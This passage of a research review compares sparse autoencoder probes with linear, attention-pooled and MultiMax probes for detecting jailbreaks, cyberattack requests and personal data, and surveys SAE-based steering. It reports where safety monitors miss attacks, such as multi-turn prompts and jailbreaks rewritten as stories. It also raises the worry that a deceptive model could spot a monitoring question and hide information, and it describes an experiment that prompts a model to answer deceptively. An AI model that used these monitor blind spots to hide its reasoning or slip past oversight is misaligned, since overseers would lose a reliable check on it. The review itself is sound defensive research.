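Barin-Pacela and colleagues also compared the methods on activations from Gemma 2 2B, using the sparse probing tasks from SAEBench and a dictionary of 16,384 latents. Learned sparse coding averaged 95.79%, the linear probe 95.62% and the SAE 94.63%.

Sparse coding beats the linear probe by only 0.17 percentage points. If each of the eight datasets had 1,000 test examples, as in the experiment on a smaller model, each average would have a standard error of about 0.2 points. The SAE's deficit of about one point is larger and in the same direction as in the other comparisons.

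The experiment shows that sparse coding can run at this scale and produce useful codes for ordinary classification. But the test examples came from the same distribution as the training examples, so it does not test new combinations of concepts, and the central claim rests on synthetic data.

### Linear probes in theory and in practice

Barin-Pacela and colleagues argue that when linear probes beat SAEs on unfamiliar inputs, the result shows that SAEs are failing but doesn't show that linear probes are good enough. By their account, a linear probe should also fail when familiar concepts appear in new combinations. Yet the linear probe in the harmful-intent study had an AUROC of about 0.999 on unseen jailbreaks, many of which presumably combined harmful requests with familiar devices such as role-play.

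Part of the explanation is that reading one concept is much easier than reading all of them. The law of Garg and colleagues covers every concept and the worst possible combination. If 100 other concepts of strength 1 are active in random directions in the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma 2 2B, their interference on a single probe partly cancels, leaving a typical error of about $\sqrt{100/2304} \approx 0.21$. Prompts that contain the probe's concept at strength 1 would still rank above prompts without it more than 99.9% of the time.

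The synthetic experiments show the same difference between one concept and many. As the number of concepts grew, linear regressions trained to read all of them recovered them less and less well, and the average correlation fell to 0.07. But the one for the first concept kept an AUROC of about 0.93 on new combinations. (It had learned from the concept's exact strength, which gave it more information than a yes-or-no label would.)

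Smith and colleagues reported AUROC, which in the three-concept example stayed at 0.96 while the probe missed half of the dangerous cases. A near-perfect AUROC on new jailbreaks therefore does not guarantee that a cut-off chosen on the training data still works. This leaves a gap in the evidence, but it does not suggest that their probe failed, since an AUROC of 0.999 leaves much less room for interference than 0.96 does.

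The synthetic split was also unusually harsh. In its training data, the first concept was absent whenever any concept from the second half of the list was active, which encouraged a probe to treat those concepts as evidence against the first. The test then paired the first concept only with concepts from the second half. Smith and colleagues did nearly the reverse. Their mix of jailbroken harmful prompts and harmless prompts that sounded dangerous discouraged a probe from relying on either cue.

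The directions in a trained model also aren't random. A chat model has to recognise harmful requests to refuse them, so training may have given harmful intent a direction with little interference from other concepts. Barin-Pacela and colleagues, by contrast, drew their directions at random and gave the activations only about as many dimensions as nonlinear recovery needs. That number of dimensions favours sparse coding over linear probes.

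*Beyond Decodability* (2025), a study of vision models, proves that perfect generalisation to new combinations is possible when a model represents concepts as linear sums. It also finds that models trained from scratch often lack this structure, even when a linear classifier can read the concepts well, and develop it only with very diverse training data. Large language models learn from far more varied data than most experimental models, which may help linear probes. The proof presumably assumes that the model has enough dimensions for the concepts, since linear storage alone was not enough in the three-concept example.

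The poor transfer of deception probes does not clearly support the theory, because different kinds of deception may be different concepts rather than one concept in new combinations. A direct test would hold out a combination of concepts in a real model. For example, one could train a harmful-intent probe on data where all the role-play is harmless, then compare it with SAE probes and sparse coding on harmful requests that use role-play. The theory predicts that the linear probe would miss many of those requests at its original cut-off, and that sparse coding would catch them only if its dictionary had learned the right directions.

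## Results that favour SAE probes, and how strong their baselines were

SAE probes have beaten linear probes in several published studies, one of which led to a commercial product. In most of these studies, the SAE probe used latents from every token of a text, while the main linear probe used only the last token's activation. So some of the advantage may come from reading more of the text rather than from the latents.

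### Latents from the whole text

The favourable evidence begins in October 2024 with Bricken and colleagues' classifiers for detecting prompts related to biological misuse. They trained the classifiers on synthetic prompts, then tested them on other synthetic sets and one human-written set. They took each latent's largest value across the tokens of each prompt (max-pooling) and fitted a logistic regression to these values. On the synthetic sets, these SAE probes matched or slightly outperformed probes on raw activations.

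The clearest gain came on prompts translated into languages such as Korean and Hebrew or encoded in formats such as base64. The SAE probe had an AUROC of 0.96 on these and the raw probe 0.90, a larger gap than on the original prompts. The raw probe also changed its classification of a harmless question about recovering from pneumonia when the question was in text-message shorthand, while the SAE probe still classified it correctly.

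On the prompts written by people, however, a probe on the last token's raw activation did better. Bricken and colleagues suggested that max-pooling may have led the classifier to overfit to spurious patterns in the synthetic prompts, since it gives the classifier about 100 times as many active latents per prompt. They asked readers to treat the results like remarks at a lab meeting, and said raw activations may be preferable when performance matters most.

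*Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring* (Tillman and Mossing, 2025) tested the method at OpenAI on a version of GPT-4o. Tillman and Mossing trained an SAE with about 512,000 latents on 136 billion tokens of general text and 7.7 billion tokens of chat. Unlike Bricken and colleagues, they did not add text related to the classification tasks. The tasks were to detect harassment, violence, wrong answers to obscure factual questions, and positive film reviews. Their probes used the 1,000 max-pooled latents whose means differed most between the classes.

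These probes beat probes on the last token's raw activation on every task except film reviews, where they did worse when labels were scarce. This is probably because the information needed to classify a review is concentrated at the last token, so the other tokens mainly add noise. An SAE probe that used only the last token did better on the reviews. On the harassment task, ten latents were enough for competitive results when there were plenty of labelled examples.

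In *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability*, Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2025) pooled latents differently. They summed each latent's values over the whole text and recorded a 1 if the total was above 1 and a 0 otherwise. They then fitted a logistic regression on all the latents rather than a selected few. They tested this on jailbreaks, harmful prompts and toxic messages in several languages, using Gemma 2 models and Gemma Scope SAEs.

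The SAE probes had an average F1 score above 0.8, and above 0.85 on the 9B models. The probes often beat both a probe on the last token's activation and a classifier based on word counts. Scores fell moderately when the probes were trained on English and tested on other languages, and training in the target language was always best.

Gallifant and colleagues' word-count baseline covers the whole text, so reading more tokens can't explain why the SAE probes beat it. Their activation baseline is weaker. It uses one token, and the main charts show it as an average over three models, which makes it easier for SAE probes on the two larger models to beat.

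### Why taking the maximum suits latents

Max-pooling the raw activations too, to make the comparison fairer, handicaps the linear probe. A latent is zero when its concept is absent, so its maximum over a text measures how strongly the concept appeared anywhere in it. A single coordinate of a raw activation usually doesn't track one concept this way, because concept directions are spread over many coordinates. Taking the maximum of each coordinate separately can also combine values from different tokens into a vector the model never produced.

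Suppose a token is more dangerous the larger $x_1 + x_2$ is, as it would be for a latent whose encoder direction is $(1, 1)$. The table compares four ways of scoring three short texts.

| Text | Activations of its tokens | Last token only | Maximum of each coordinate, then score | Score of each token, then maximum | Attention pooling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | (1.5, 1.5), (0, 0), (0, 0) | 0 | 3 | 3 | 2.7 |
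| Harmless | (2, 0), (0, 2), (0, 0) | 0 | 4 | 2 | 1.9 |
| Harmless | (0, 0), (0, 0), (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Pooling the coordinates turns the three texts into $(1.5, 1.5)$, $(2, 2)$ and $(0, 0)$. The harmful text lies on a straight line between the two harmless ones, so no linear probe can separate it from both. A max-pooled latent avoids this problem because it scores each token before taking the maximum.

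Kantamneni and colleagues criticised the max-pooled raw baseline used by Bricken and colleagues because max-pooling worked poorly on raw activations in their own tests. Tillman and Mossing found the same. Bricken and colleagues seem to have found that it helped on their synthetic prompts, so whether max-pooling weakens the baseline may depend on the data.

A fairer baseline can learn which tokens to read. Kantamneni and colleagues used an attention-pooled probe, named after the mechanism by which language models combine information from different tokens. For a text with activations $x_1, \dots, x_n$, it computes

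$$\text{score} = \sum_{t=1}^{n} a_t\,(v \cdot x_t), \qquad a_t = \frac{e^{\,q \cdot x_t}}{\sum_{s=1}^{n} e^{\,q \cdot x_s}} .$$

The vector $v$ scores each token, as an ordinary linear probe would. The vector $q$ determines how much weight $a_t$ each token gets, and the weights add up to 1. Training fits both vectors to the labelled texts. The last column of the table uses $q = v = (1, 1)$, which puts about 91% of the weight on the dangerous token of the harmful text.

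Kantamneni and colleagues ran this comparison on 60 randomly chosen datasets from their benchmark, using SAE probes with 128 latents.

| SAE probes | Baselines | Share of datasets where SAE probes won |
|---|---|---|
| Last token | Last token | 2.2% |
| Max-pooled | Last token | 19.6% |
| Last token or max-pooled | Last token or attention-pooled | 8.7% |

In the last row, each method used the form of pooling that scored best on validation. SAE probes won nine times as often when only they had access to the whole text, but giving the baselines the same access removed more than half of those wins.

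These percentages correspond to only 1, 9 and 4 wins out of 46 datasets. No other total up to 60 gives all three figures, so the researchers may have left some of the 60 datasets out of the count. If so, the effect of the better baseline is a difference of five datasets. This is still good evidence that a comparison with last-token probes can make SAE probes look better than they are, but a poor estimate of how much better.

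After a two-week project, Kantamneni and Engels published a post recommending SAE probes for small datasets and mislabelled data. Some of the apparent wins on mislabelled data proved unreliable once they chose methods by validation score instead of test score. They revised the post when the full paper came out, and the paper acknowledges that proper baselines overturned some of their early conclusions.

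### What pooling leaves unexplained

None of the three favourable studies of whole texts included an attention-pooled probe, though Bricken and colleagues suggested that attention pooling might improve both kinds of classifier. Kantamneni and colleagues pointed out that Gallifant and colleagues had compared their method only with single-token probes. Kantamneni and colleagues also found that turning latents into zeros and ones did not significantly help in their own benchmark.

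Better baselines would probably shrink the advantages in these studies but might not remove them. SAE probes still won on a few datasets after Kantamneni and colleagues added attention pooling to the baselines. Pooling isn't always enough to put SAE probes ahead, though. In the harmful-intent study, Smith and colleagues mostly used max-pooling, and their linear probe still generalised better.

One of Tillman and Mossing's experiments casts doubt on the role of sparsity. They max-pooled the encoder's outputs before applying the threshold that sets most of them to zero. A probe on these outputs computes

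$$\text{score} = c + \sum_{i} w_i \,\max_t\,(e_i \cdot x_t + b_i),$$

where $e_i$ and $b_i$ are the encoder's direction and bias for latent $i$, and $w_i$ and $c$ come from the labelled data. It performed about as well as a probe on the max-pooled latents, so the thresholds that make an SAE sparse contributed nothing measurable. This makes sense because the maximum already discards a latent's weaker values. What remains of the SAE is a large collection of directions, and Tillman and Mossing did not test whether another collection, such as random directions, would have worked as well.

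The threshold does matter when a probe reads a single token. For the film reviews, a last-token probe on the SAE outputs before the threshold was competitive with the raw-activation probe. The threshold removes weak signals that the task needs, leaving only 64 of about 512,000 latents active on each token.

Results are mixed when test inputs differ from the training data. Tillman and Mossing trained probes for harassment and violence on English passages and tested them on other languages. They also tested transfer between single messages and multi-turn conversations. In two of the four cases, both involving a change of language, SAE probes generalised worse than last-token probes that were equally good on familiar data. The methods performed more similarly when the format changed. Bricken and colleagues had found that SAE probes generalised better to translated prompts, but their test set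 also contained encoded text, and their SAE had been trained on much more text about the relevant subject. There is therefore little support for a general claim that latents are more robust to a change of language.

Tillman and Mossing also tried a simpler way of gathering information from the whole text. They added a question to the end of each passage, such as whether it contained violence, and trained a linear probe on the final token's activation. To answer the question, the model has to collect the relevant information at that token. These prompted probes needed fewer labelled examples than SAE probes and performed about equally well when examples were plentiful. In all four tests with changed inputs, they generalised at least as well as ordinary last-token probes.

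Prompted probes need more compute because the model has to process the passage again with the question attached. If the question comes only at the end, the model can process the passage once for several questions. Tillman and Mossing recommend prompted probes when there is enough compute for the extra pass and SAE probes when there isn't. An attention-pooled probe also needs no extra pass, so the second recommendation depends on a comparison between it and SAE probes that they did not make. They also argue for avoiding the extra pass on safety grounds, because a deceptive model might recognise the monitoring question and hide relevant information.

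### Personal data at Rakuten

The most persuasive favourable result comes from a task that requires no pooling. Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* (2025) describes a filter for personal data in messages to AI agents run by the Japanese technology company Rakuten. The probes classified each token as part of a name, an address, a phone number, an email address or none of these. The developers could not train on real customers' data, so they trained the probes on synthetic messages in English and Japanese and tested them on real ones.

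The real messages varied more in format and length than the synthetic ones and contained a different mix of personal data, which is the kind of change SAE probes were supposed to handle well. Goodfire reports that SAE probes had higher recall on the real messages than probes on raw activations, and that their performance fell considerably less in the move from synthetic to real data. Recall mattered most because a missed item would expose a customer's data. Rakuten deployed the SAE probes, which Goodfire believes was the first use of SAEs in a company's language-model guardrails.

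Goodfire sells interpretability tools and services, and its customer page, *How Rakuten secures reliable AI experiences for 44M+ monthly users*, presents the project as a success for its Ember platform. This commercial interest is a reason to look closely at the comparisons, but the research post does report several results that don't favour SAEs.

The probes used activations from Llama 3.1 8B, which ran alongside the model that answered users. The best SAE probe had an F1 score of 96%, while asking the same Llama model to find the personal data gave 51%. Larger models could match the probe when asked directly, but they cost 10 times (GPT-5 Mini) to 500 times (Claude Opus 4.1) as much. These figures support probes in general. Goodfire notes that probes on raw activations would bring the same savings.

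The evidence for SAEs in particular comes from four other baselines:

- A probe on raw activations used XGBoost, a method that combines many decision trees. Goodfire also reported one that used a random forest, the same kind of classifier as in its SAE probe.
- An attention probe used raw activations.
- Another attention probe used SAE latents.
- DeBERTa, a much smaller language model, was fine-tuned on the same task.

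The SAE probe beat all the other probes but not DeBERTa. The two had similar recall when a prediction had to match the exact boundaries of a name or address, but DeBERTa did better when covering half of it was enough. Tillman and Mossing likewise mention that a much smaller fine-tuned moderation model, trained on more data, matched or slightly beat their best methods. Goodfire defends probes by arguing that a company can add new ones to the same model at almost no cost, without affecting those already in use.

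Decision trees may have favoured the latents for much the same reason that max-pooling does. A standard tree splits the data on one input at a time. It can test whether a latent is active with one split, but it needs many splits to approximate a direction spread over the 4,096 coordinates of a Llama activation. Bricken and colleagues also found that latents beat raw activations in decision trees, although both did worse than with logistic regression. Goodfire tried logistic regression too and says it chose the best classifier for each kind of input, so it had a reason to use trees. But its tests with corrupted labels, which generally favoured SAE probes, used random forests for nearly all the probes.

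Attention probes don't have this weakness, but the ones trained on raw activations and on SAE latents both still did worse than the SAE probe. The result on SAE latents suggests that the choice of classifier mattered as well as the choice of inputs. A logistic regression on each kind of input, tested on the real messages, would help separate the two effects.

Goodfire was surprised by the result and offers several explanations for why it differs from earlier work. One is that the change from synthetic to real data was larger than the changes in other studies. The size of the change alone doesn't seem to explain the result, because SAE probes failed when sentences were translated into French, which was also a large change. Another explanation is that the SAE was small, with only 8 latents for each dimension of the activation. But Kantamneni and colleagues used an even smaller ratio, about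 4.6, in their label-noise test and found no average gain. Goodfire's separate Japanese SAE had a ratio of 32, and probes on it still beat probes on raw activations when the data was similar to the training set.

The language of the data is a more promising explanation. On synthetic data, SAE probes did better than raw probes in Japanese and on the mixed set, but not in English alone. Llama 3.1 does not officially support Japanese, while Goodfire trained its mixed-language SAE on English and Japanese text. The SAE probe could therefore benefit from unlabelled Japanese text that the raw probe never used. Retraining Goodfire's SAE without Japanese text would test this.

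The task may also matter. Phone numbers and email addresses are concrete patterns, so an SAE could easily have latents for them, but it is less likely to have latents for harmful intent. The pooling objection doesn't apply to Goodfire's result, but success at finding phone numbers is weak evidence that SAE probes will detect harmful intent or deception in new settings.

### Probes deployed in Gemini

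Google's work on probes sets a more demanding standard for future comparisons. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes on the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Their findings informed the probes that Google now runs in user-facing versions of Gemini.

The training data contained short attacks, multi-turn attacks, ordinary requests, and legitimate security questions that looked like attacks. Prompts with jailbreaks appeared only in the test data, as did very long prompts, most of which were code. The long harmless prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

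Averaging a linear probe's score over all the tokens failed badly on long attacks, because a short harmful request barely changes the average. Attention pooling was better in theory but still diluted the signal. Suppose a harmful token has $q \cdot x_t = 8$ and every other token has 0. In a prompt of 1,000 tokens, the harmful one gets a weight of

$$\frac{e^8}{e^8 + 999} \approx 0.75 ,$$

but in a prompt of a million tokens its weight is only 0.003.

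Kramár and colleagues replaced the weighted average with a maximum. Their MultiMax probe first passes each activation through a small neural network to get $y_t$, then computes

$$\text{score} = \sum_{h=1}^{H} \max_t\,(v_h \cdot y_t),$$

where $v_1, \dots, v_H$ are directions learned from the labelled data. A maximum isn't diluted by harmless tokens, but every extra token is another chance for a false alarm. If one harmless token in a million scores above the cut-off, a prompt of 1,000 tokens has a 0.1% chance of a false alarm and one of 900,000 tokens has a 59% chance.

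The architecture they chose for further study slides a ten-token window along the prompt, computes an attention-weighted average within each window and takes the largest result. Averaging reduces the influence of a single unusual token, and taking the largest result prevents the length of the prompt from diluting a harmful passage.

The table gives error rates at cut-offs the researchers chose on separate validation data. False alarms on ordinary requests count most towards the overall error.

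| Classifier | False alarms, long prompts | Missed, long attacks | Missed, multi-turn attacks | Missed, known jailbreaks | Overall error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, averaged | 0.5% | 99.1% | 63.3% | 70.5% | 6.18% |
| Attention | 0.0% | 87.9% | 35.9% | 2.4% | 3.53% |
| MultiMax | 7.8% | 0.4% | 30.5% | 5.2% | 5.35% |
| Sliding window | 1.2% | 3.0% | 26.3% | 2.4% | 2.64% |
| Attention, also trained on long prompts | 1.2% | 1.3% | 29.3% | 3.3% | 2.38% |
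| Gemini 2.5 Flash, asked directly | 0.7% | 6.1% | 13.5% | 8.7% | 2.04% |

The sliding window reduced missed jailbreaks from 70.5% to 2.4% with raw activations and the same training data. So a researcher who compared an SAE probe only with the averaged linear probe could report a large improvement on long prompts and jailbreaks even if the latents didn't help.

Training on long prompts let an ordinary attention probe handle them, but it made training 22 times as expensive. A better architecture alone was not enough for the other changes in the inputs, and Kramár and colleagues conclude that broad generalisation requires both a suitable architecture and varied training data. Even with both, the sliding-window probe missed about a quarter of multi-turn attacks, a type included in its training data, and 42% of attacks that Gemini 2.5 Pro had rewritten as stories. Having Gemini 2.5 Flash also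 classify the 8% of prompts with the least certain probe scores gave a lower overall error than using the probe or Flash alone, though the margins of error were wide.

The main comparison contains no SAE probes, so it doesn't show whether latents would have helped. But the MultiMax probe is very similar in form to Tillman and Mossing's max-pooled SAE probe. Both score every token along many directions, take the maximum for each direction and add up the results. Kramár and colleagues also used Google's AlphaEvolve system to search automatically for better probe designs. Early on, the search produced a design even closer to the SAE probe, a MultiMax probe with a learned weight for each maximum.

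The main difference is that an SAE learns its directions from unlabelled text, while MultiMax learns them from labelled examples. SAE directions should therefore be most useful when labelled examples are scarce but unlabelled text from the right domain is plentiful, as was the case for Japanese at Rakuten. None of these studies compared the two kinds of direction within the same max-pooled probe.

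## Steering and unlearning with SAE features

A detector uses an SAE's encoder, while steering uses its dictionary. To push a model towards the concept of latent $i$, researchers add that latent's dictionary direction $d_i$ to the activation while the model writes:

$$x' = x + \alpha\, d_i .$$

The strength $\alpha$ has to be tuned, because a small value changes nothing and a large one makes the text incoherent. A close variant, clamping, holds the latent at a fixed value $c$, which changes the activation to $x + (c - z_i)\,d_i$. Templeton and colleagues used clamping in 2024 to make Claude 3 Sonnet keep bringing up the Golden Gate Bridge.

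The baselines include prompting and DiffMean, which steers the model by adding the difference between its mean activations on texts with and without the concept. Another baseline is fine-tuning the model on texts that contain the concept, often with LoRA, which trains a small set of extra weights and leaves the original ones unchanged.

### AxBench

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared all of these on two layers each of the chat versions of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, with 500 concepts per layer. The concepts came from published descriptions of Gemma Scope latents, so the SAE had a latent for every concept, provided the description was right. The supervised methods learned each concept from up to 144 synthetic examples.

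In the steering test, each method had to work a concept into the model's answers to ordinary instructions. A language model rated each answer 0, 1 or 2 for the presence of the concept ($c$), relevance to the instruction ($r$) and fluency ($f$). The overall score is the harmonic mean,

$$\frac{3}{1/c + 1/r + 1/f},$$

which is zero if any rating is zero. Ratings of 1, 2 and 2 give 1.5. The researchers chose the strength for each concept on five instructions and scored the method on five others. In the detection test, the methods had to recognise texts that contained the concept, and some of the other texts used a related word in a different sense.

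| Method | Steering (0 to 2) | Detection (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| LoReFT, the best fine-tuning method | 0.741 | – |
| LoRA | 0.615 | – |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.543 | 0.938 |
| DiffMean | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| SAE latent, chosen by its description | 0.165 | 0.695 |
| SAE latent, chosen with labelled examples | 0.157 | 0.917 |
| Linear probe | 0.098 | 0.940 |
| Word counts | – | 0.914 |

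Counting ties as half a win, prompting beat the SAE on 94.5% of concepts and DiffMean beat it on 58.7%. The SAE was only somewhat worse than DiffMean, a simple way of finding a direction, and both were far behind prompting. Prompting also gained most from the larger model. Its score rose from about 0.71 on the 2B model to 1.07 on the 9B model, while the SAE's stayed near 0.165.

The SAE's poor steering score isn't simply due to a limit on what adding a single direction can do. ReFT-r1, a method from Wu and colleagues, trains one direction to both detect and steer, and it steered much better than the SAE and came close to LoRA.

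The SAE's detection score mostly reflects bad descriptions of its latents. When Wu and colleagues instead picked the latent with the best AUROC on the training examples, detection rose from 0.695 to 0.917, while the steering score fell slightly. Counting words did almost as well at detection, so that task was fairly easy. The researchers accept that the descriptions explain part of the SAE's poor performance, since they often concern particular tokens and miss broader ideas.

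An intervention also looks more useful when the model starts from a bad prompt. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a survey, reanalyses an experiment in which researchers amplified a sentiment circuit inside Gemma 2 2B. This raised the model's F1 score for classifying sentiment from 45 to 82 with the worst of four prompts, and from 86 to 89 with the best.

### Choosing latents by their effect

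Let $F$ be some output of the model, such as the log-probability of a word, and $\nabla F$ its gradient with respect to the activation. For a small $\alpha$, steering changes $F$ by about

$$\alpha\,(d_i \cdot \nabla F) .$$

The steering formula does not include the latent's value $z_i$. A latent can therefore be active on every text about hair even if adding its direction does little to make the model write about hair. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) argues that this explains much of the AxBench result, because researchers usually choose latents by the texts that activate them.

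Their alternative starts by comparing a latent's dictionary direction with the model's output weights, which gives the 20 tokens that the direction most favours. They then run the model once on the neutral opening "In my experience," with the latent turned up strongly. Of the 20 tokens, they take the one that the model now ranks highest. If its rank is $r$, its probability is $p$ and the vocabulary has $|V|$ tokens, the output score is

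$$S_{\text{out}} = \left(1 - \frac{r}{|V|}\right) p \;\;\text{with steering} \;-\; \left(1 - \frac{r}{|V|}\right) p \;\;\text{without it.}$$

The second term is close to zero on a neutral prompt, so in practice it is left out. When the token ranks near the top of a very large vocabulary, its rank hardly affects the score, which is then roughly the probability that the model's next token is one the latent promotes. Computing the score requires no labelled data.

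A latent in layer 8 of Gemma 2 2B, for example, was active on the word "primary" and had an output score of 0.000005. Turning it up had no visible effect until the model began repeating "school", as if completing "primary school". A latent for hair in layer 22 had an output score of 0.81, and at a suitable strength the model wrote a sensible sentence about a girl whose hair was a mess. In a random sample of latents from every layer, those that matched their input tokens were mostly in early layers, those with high output scores were mostly in late layers, and few had both properties.

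Arad and colleagues first tested the score by counting how often steered text contained a latent's 20 tokens. Keeping only the highest-scoring latents roughly doubled the count, but the test is partly circular, since the score measures how strongly a latent promotes those same tokens. Their rerun of AxBench on the 9B model is a better test.

| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE, as Wu and colleagues reported | 0.191 | 0.140 |
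| SAE, rerun with all latents | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE, rerun with output scores of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| LoRA, as Wu and colleagues reported | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| Prompting, as Wu and colleagues reported | 1.075 | 1.072 |

Arad and colleagues claim a two- to threefold improvement, based on comparing the third row with the first. Choosing latents by output score multiplied the result of their own rerun by 1.9 at layer 20 and 1.2 at layer 31. The rest of the gain came from other differences, such as a new judge (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) and different instructions. They did not rerun LoRA or prompting, which might also have scored higher under the new conditions.

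The filtered SAE average also leaves out every concept whose latent failed the filter, while the baseline averages include them all. Concepts that pass may be easier to express, since those that come down to a few words are more likely to pass. The benefit at layer 20 also varied with the cut-off. The average was 0.373 with a cut-off of 0.001 and 0.338 with a stricter one of 0.01. I think the output score is a good way to avoid useless latents, but it doesn't help when a concept has no latent that passes.

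Another way to look for latents is to run a DiffMean direction through the SAE's encoder. This can mislead because the direction is a difference between two activations, so it points away from concepts that are more common in the contrasting texts, and a latent cannot take a negative value to represent that. *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?* (2024) describes earlier work on GPT-2 XL in which some latents found this way seemed irrelevant to the behaviour, and removing them sometimes improved steering.

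### Better labels and neighbouring latents

In May 2026, Jørgensen and Hansen responded to AxBench in *Steering LLMs?* by labeling latents with tags that people had given to posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer forums, instead of descriptions written by language models. For each latent, they measured the share of a post's tokens on which it was active, and predicted a tag when that share passed a threshold. They scored the predictions with a version of F1 that adjusts for how common a tag is. After dropping tags with fewer than 50 posts and latents with output scores below 0.001, they kept the 50 best latent-tag pairs.

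On several forums, these latents steered the chat version of Gemma 2 9B about as well as LoRA had in AxBench. Prompting still did better, although the paper's title says that SAEs can outperform simple baselines.

The comparison with LoRA is loose because Jørgensen and Hansen copied the LoRA score and the other baselines from AxBench, which used different layers and concepts. They did rerun prompting and a sample of 100 latents with their original descriptions. Prompting scored higher with the Stack Exchange tags than with the original descriptions, so the new concepts were probably easier, and LoRA might have scored higher on them too. Their procedure also picks the concepts for which the SAE has the best latents, so it doesn't test how well an SAE can steer towards a concept chosen beforehand.

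They list choosing a separate strength for each latent as another change from AxBench. But Wu and colleagues report that they also chose the strength separately for each concept, so this is unlikely to explain the improvement.

The ratings for concept presence are stronger evidence that the labels helped. Steering scored well below prompting on this rating with the original descriptions, but the new labels closed most of the gap. Steering's remaining disadvantage was largely lower fluency and relevance. When Jørgensen and Hansen amplified a latent for alcohol and asked how to say "good evening" in French, the model answered correctly and then advised the user to drink responsibly. With a latent for China amplified, it answered a question about places to visit in Montgomery, Alabama, with a guide to Beijing. The first answer scored 1.5 and the second 0.

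Their results also suggest that the output score matters less than Arad and colleagues had found. Removing it lowered performance only modestly, and the latents selected without it still steered better than random ones under the original descriptions. They could not get the method to steer Llama 3.1 8B well. They describe steering as controlled damage to the model and consider it more useful for checking what a latent does than for products.

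Liu, Wang and Zou (August 2026) studied steering with many latents at once in *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection*. Existing methods rank latents by how differently they behave on two contrasting sets of outputs and keep the highest-ranked ones. The researchers found that replacing half of the top 100 with random latents ranked slightly lower sometimes improved steering. They suspected that feature splitting had spread one concept over several latents with similar directions, some of them ranked low. Their method therefore keeps the top-ranked latents and adds the nearest neighbours of each, giving less weight to neighbours whose directions are less similar.

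They tested this with four ranking methods on three tasks: controlling sentiment, reducing toxicity, and handling conflicts between the model's learned knowledge and a given text. On Gemma 2 2B and Llama 2 7B, adding neighbours raised the success rate in all 24 comparisons, typically by a little over one percentage point and at most by 4.5. On Gemma 3 12B, it helped in 11 of 12 comparisons.

Liu and colleagues did not compare their method with prompting or fine-tuning, so their gains don't counter AxBench's main finding. They did compare it with the difference of class means, which they call CAA (their "Diffmean" is a method for ranking latents). The best set of latents beat CAA by at least 4 points on five of the six combinations of model and task. On the sixth, knowledge conflicts with Gemma 2 2B, it scored 60.1% against CAA's 60.3%. A large set of latents may therefore be a better source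 of steering directions than the single latents in AxBench.

Feature splitting is a less convincing explanation for the gains. In the published examples for reducing toxicity, a latent for anger had neighbours for profanity and strong negative emotion, with cosine similarities of about 0.2. But a latent for medical test results had a neighbour for punctuation marks, and one for differing values in relationships had a neighbour for coding errors, both with similarities of 0.44. The closest directions in these examples had the least related descriptions, though the descriptions may be wrong.

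### Good detectors that steer badly

The linear probe in AxBench detected concepts as well as DiffMean but steered less than half as well. Training gives a probe whatever weights separate the classes best, and some of those weights serve to cancel other concepts. With concept directions $(1, 0)$ and $(0.6, 0.8)$, for instance, the probe that reads only the first is $(1, -0.75)$. But

$$(1, -0.75) \;\approx\; 1.56\,(1, 0) \;-\; 0.94\,(0.6, 0.8),$$

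so adding the probe's direction to an activation strengthens the first concept and suppresses the second. This is also a reason to steer with an SAE's dictionary and not with its encoder, which faces the same problem of interference.

*What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) measured how badly correlations predict the effect of changing a latent. In one example, Gemma 2 9B completed a sentence about the language spoken in Turkey. Zeroing the top-ranked latent barely changed the probability of "Turkish", while zeroing the 23rd-ranked one raised it from 0.349 to 0.403. Across four pairs of models and SAEs, gradients correctly predicted the direction of the effect in 91–97% of the cases where there was one, compared with 17–35% for linear probes. The probes probably did worse than chance because they read only the last token, so they predicted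 no change for latents active only on earlier tokens.

The researchers also prove that it is impossible to determine from activations and outputs alone how the model would respond to a push in a direction along which the activations never vary. In their data, almost all of a typical steering push was in such directions. This was nearly inevitable because they compared prompts in groups of at most 11, which can vary along at most ten directions. Anyone with access to the model's weights can avoid the problem by computing gradients, which takes one backward pass per prompt.

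In *Decodability is Not Causality* (September 2026), Tiwari, Davis and colleagues told the chat version of Gemma 2 9B to answer deceptively when asked whether statements were true or false. A probe with direction $w$ separated true statements from false ones with an AUROC of 0.98. They ranked the latents of a Gemma Scope SAE by $|w \cdot d_i|$, which measures how closely each latent's dictionary direction $d_i$ matches the probe, then removed 16 latents at a time and counted how often the model's answer changed.

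| What the researchers removed | Answers that changed |
|---|---|
| The whole probe direction | 18.1% |
| 16 latents that contribute most to the probe's score | 17.6% |
| 16 latents high in both the probe and gradient rankings | 12.1% |
| 16 latents closest to the probe direction | 6.1% |
| 16 latents with the largest gradients | 5.4% |
| 16 random latents | 0.8% |

The latents closest to the probe direction moved the probe's score more than three times as much as the latents high in both rankings, yet changed half as many answers. A latent can align with a good detector and still have little influence on behaviour. But the probe direction as a whole did influence behaviour, and so did the latents in the second row, which the researchers found using only the probe and the latents' activity. The experiment is stronger evidence against judging latents by their angle to a probe than against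 probes in general.

The weak result for large gradients does not necessarily contradict Guo and colleagues, because the two papers use different quantities. Setting latent $i$ to zero changes the output by about $-z_i\,(d_i \cdot \nabla F)$. Guo and colleagues include the activation $z_i$ in their predictions, while Tiwari and colleagues rank latents by the gradient alone, so some of their top latents may hardly be active on these prompts.

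The intervention did not make the model more honest. The model had answered "True" to 89% of the statements beforehand, and in one test 86 of the 90 changed answers went from "True" to "False". Its accuracy fell from 40% to 33%. The latents may reflect a preference for saying "True" more than deception. The study covers only one model, layer and SAE.

### Removing hazardous knowledge

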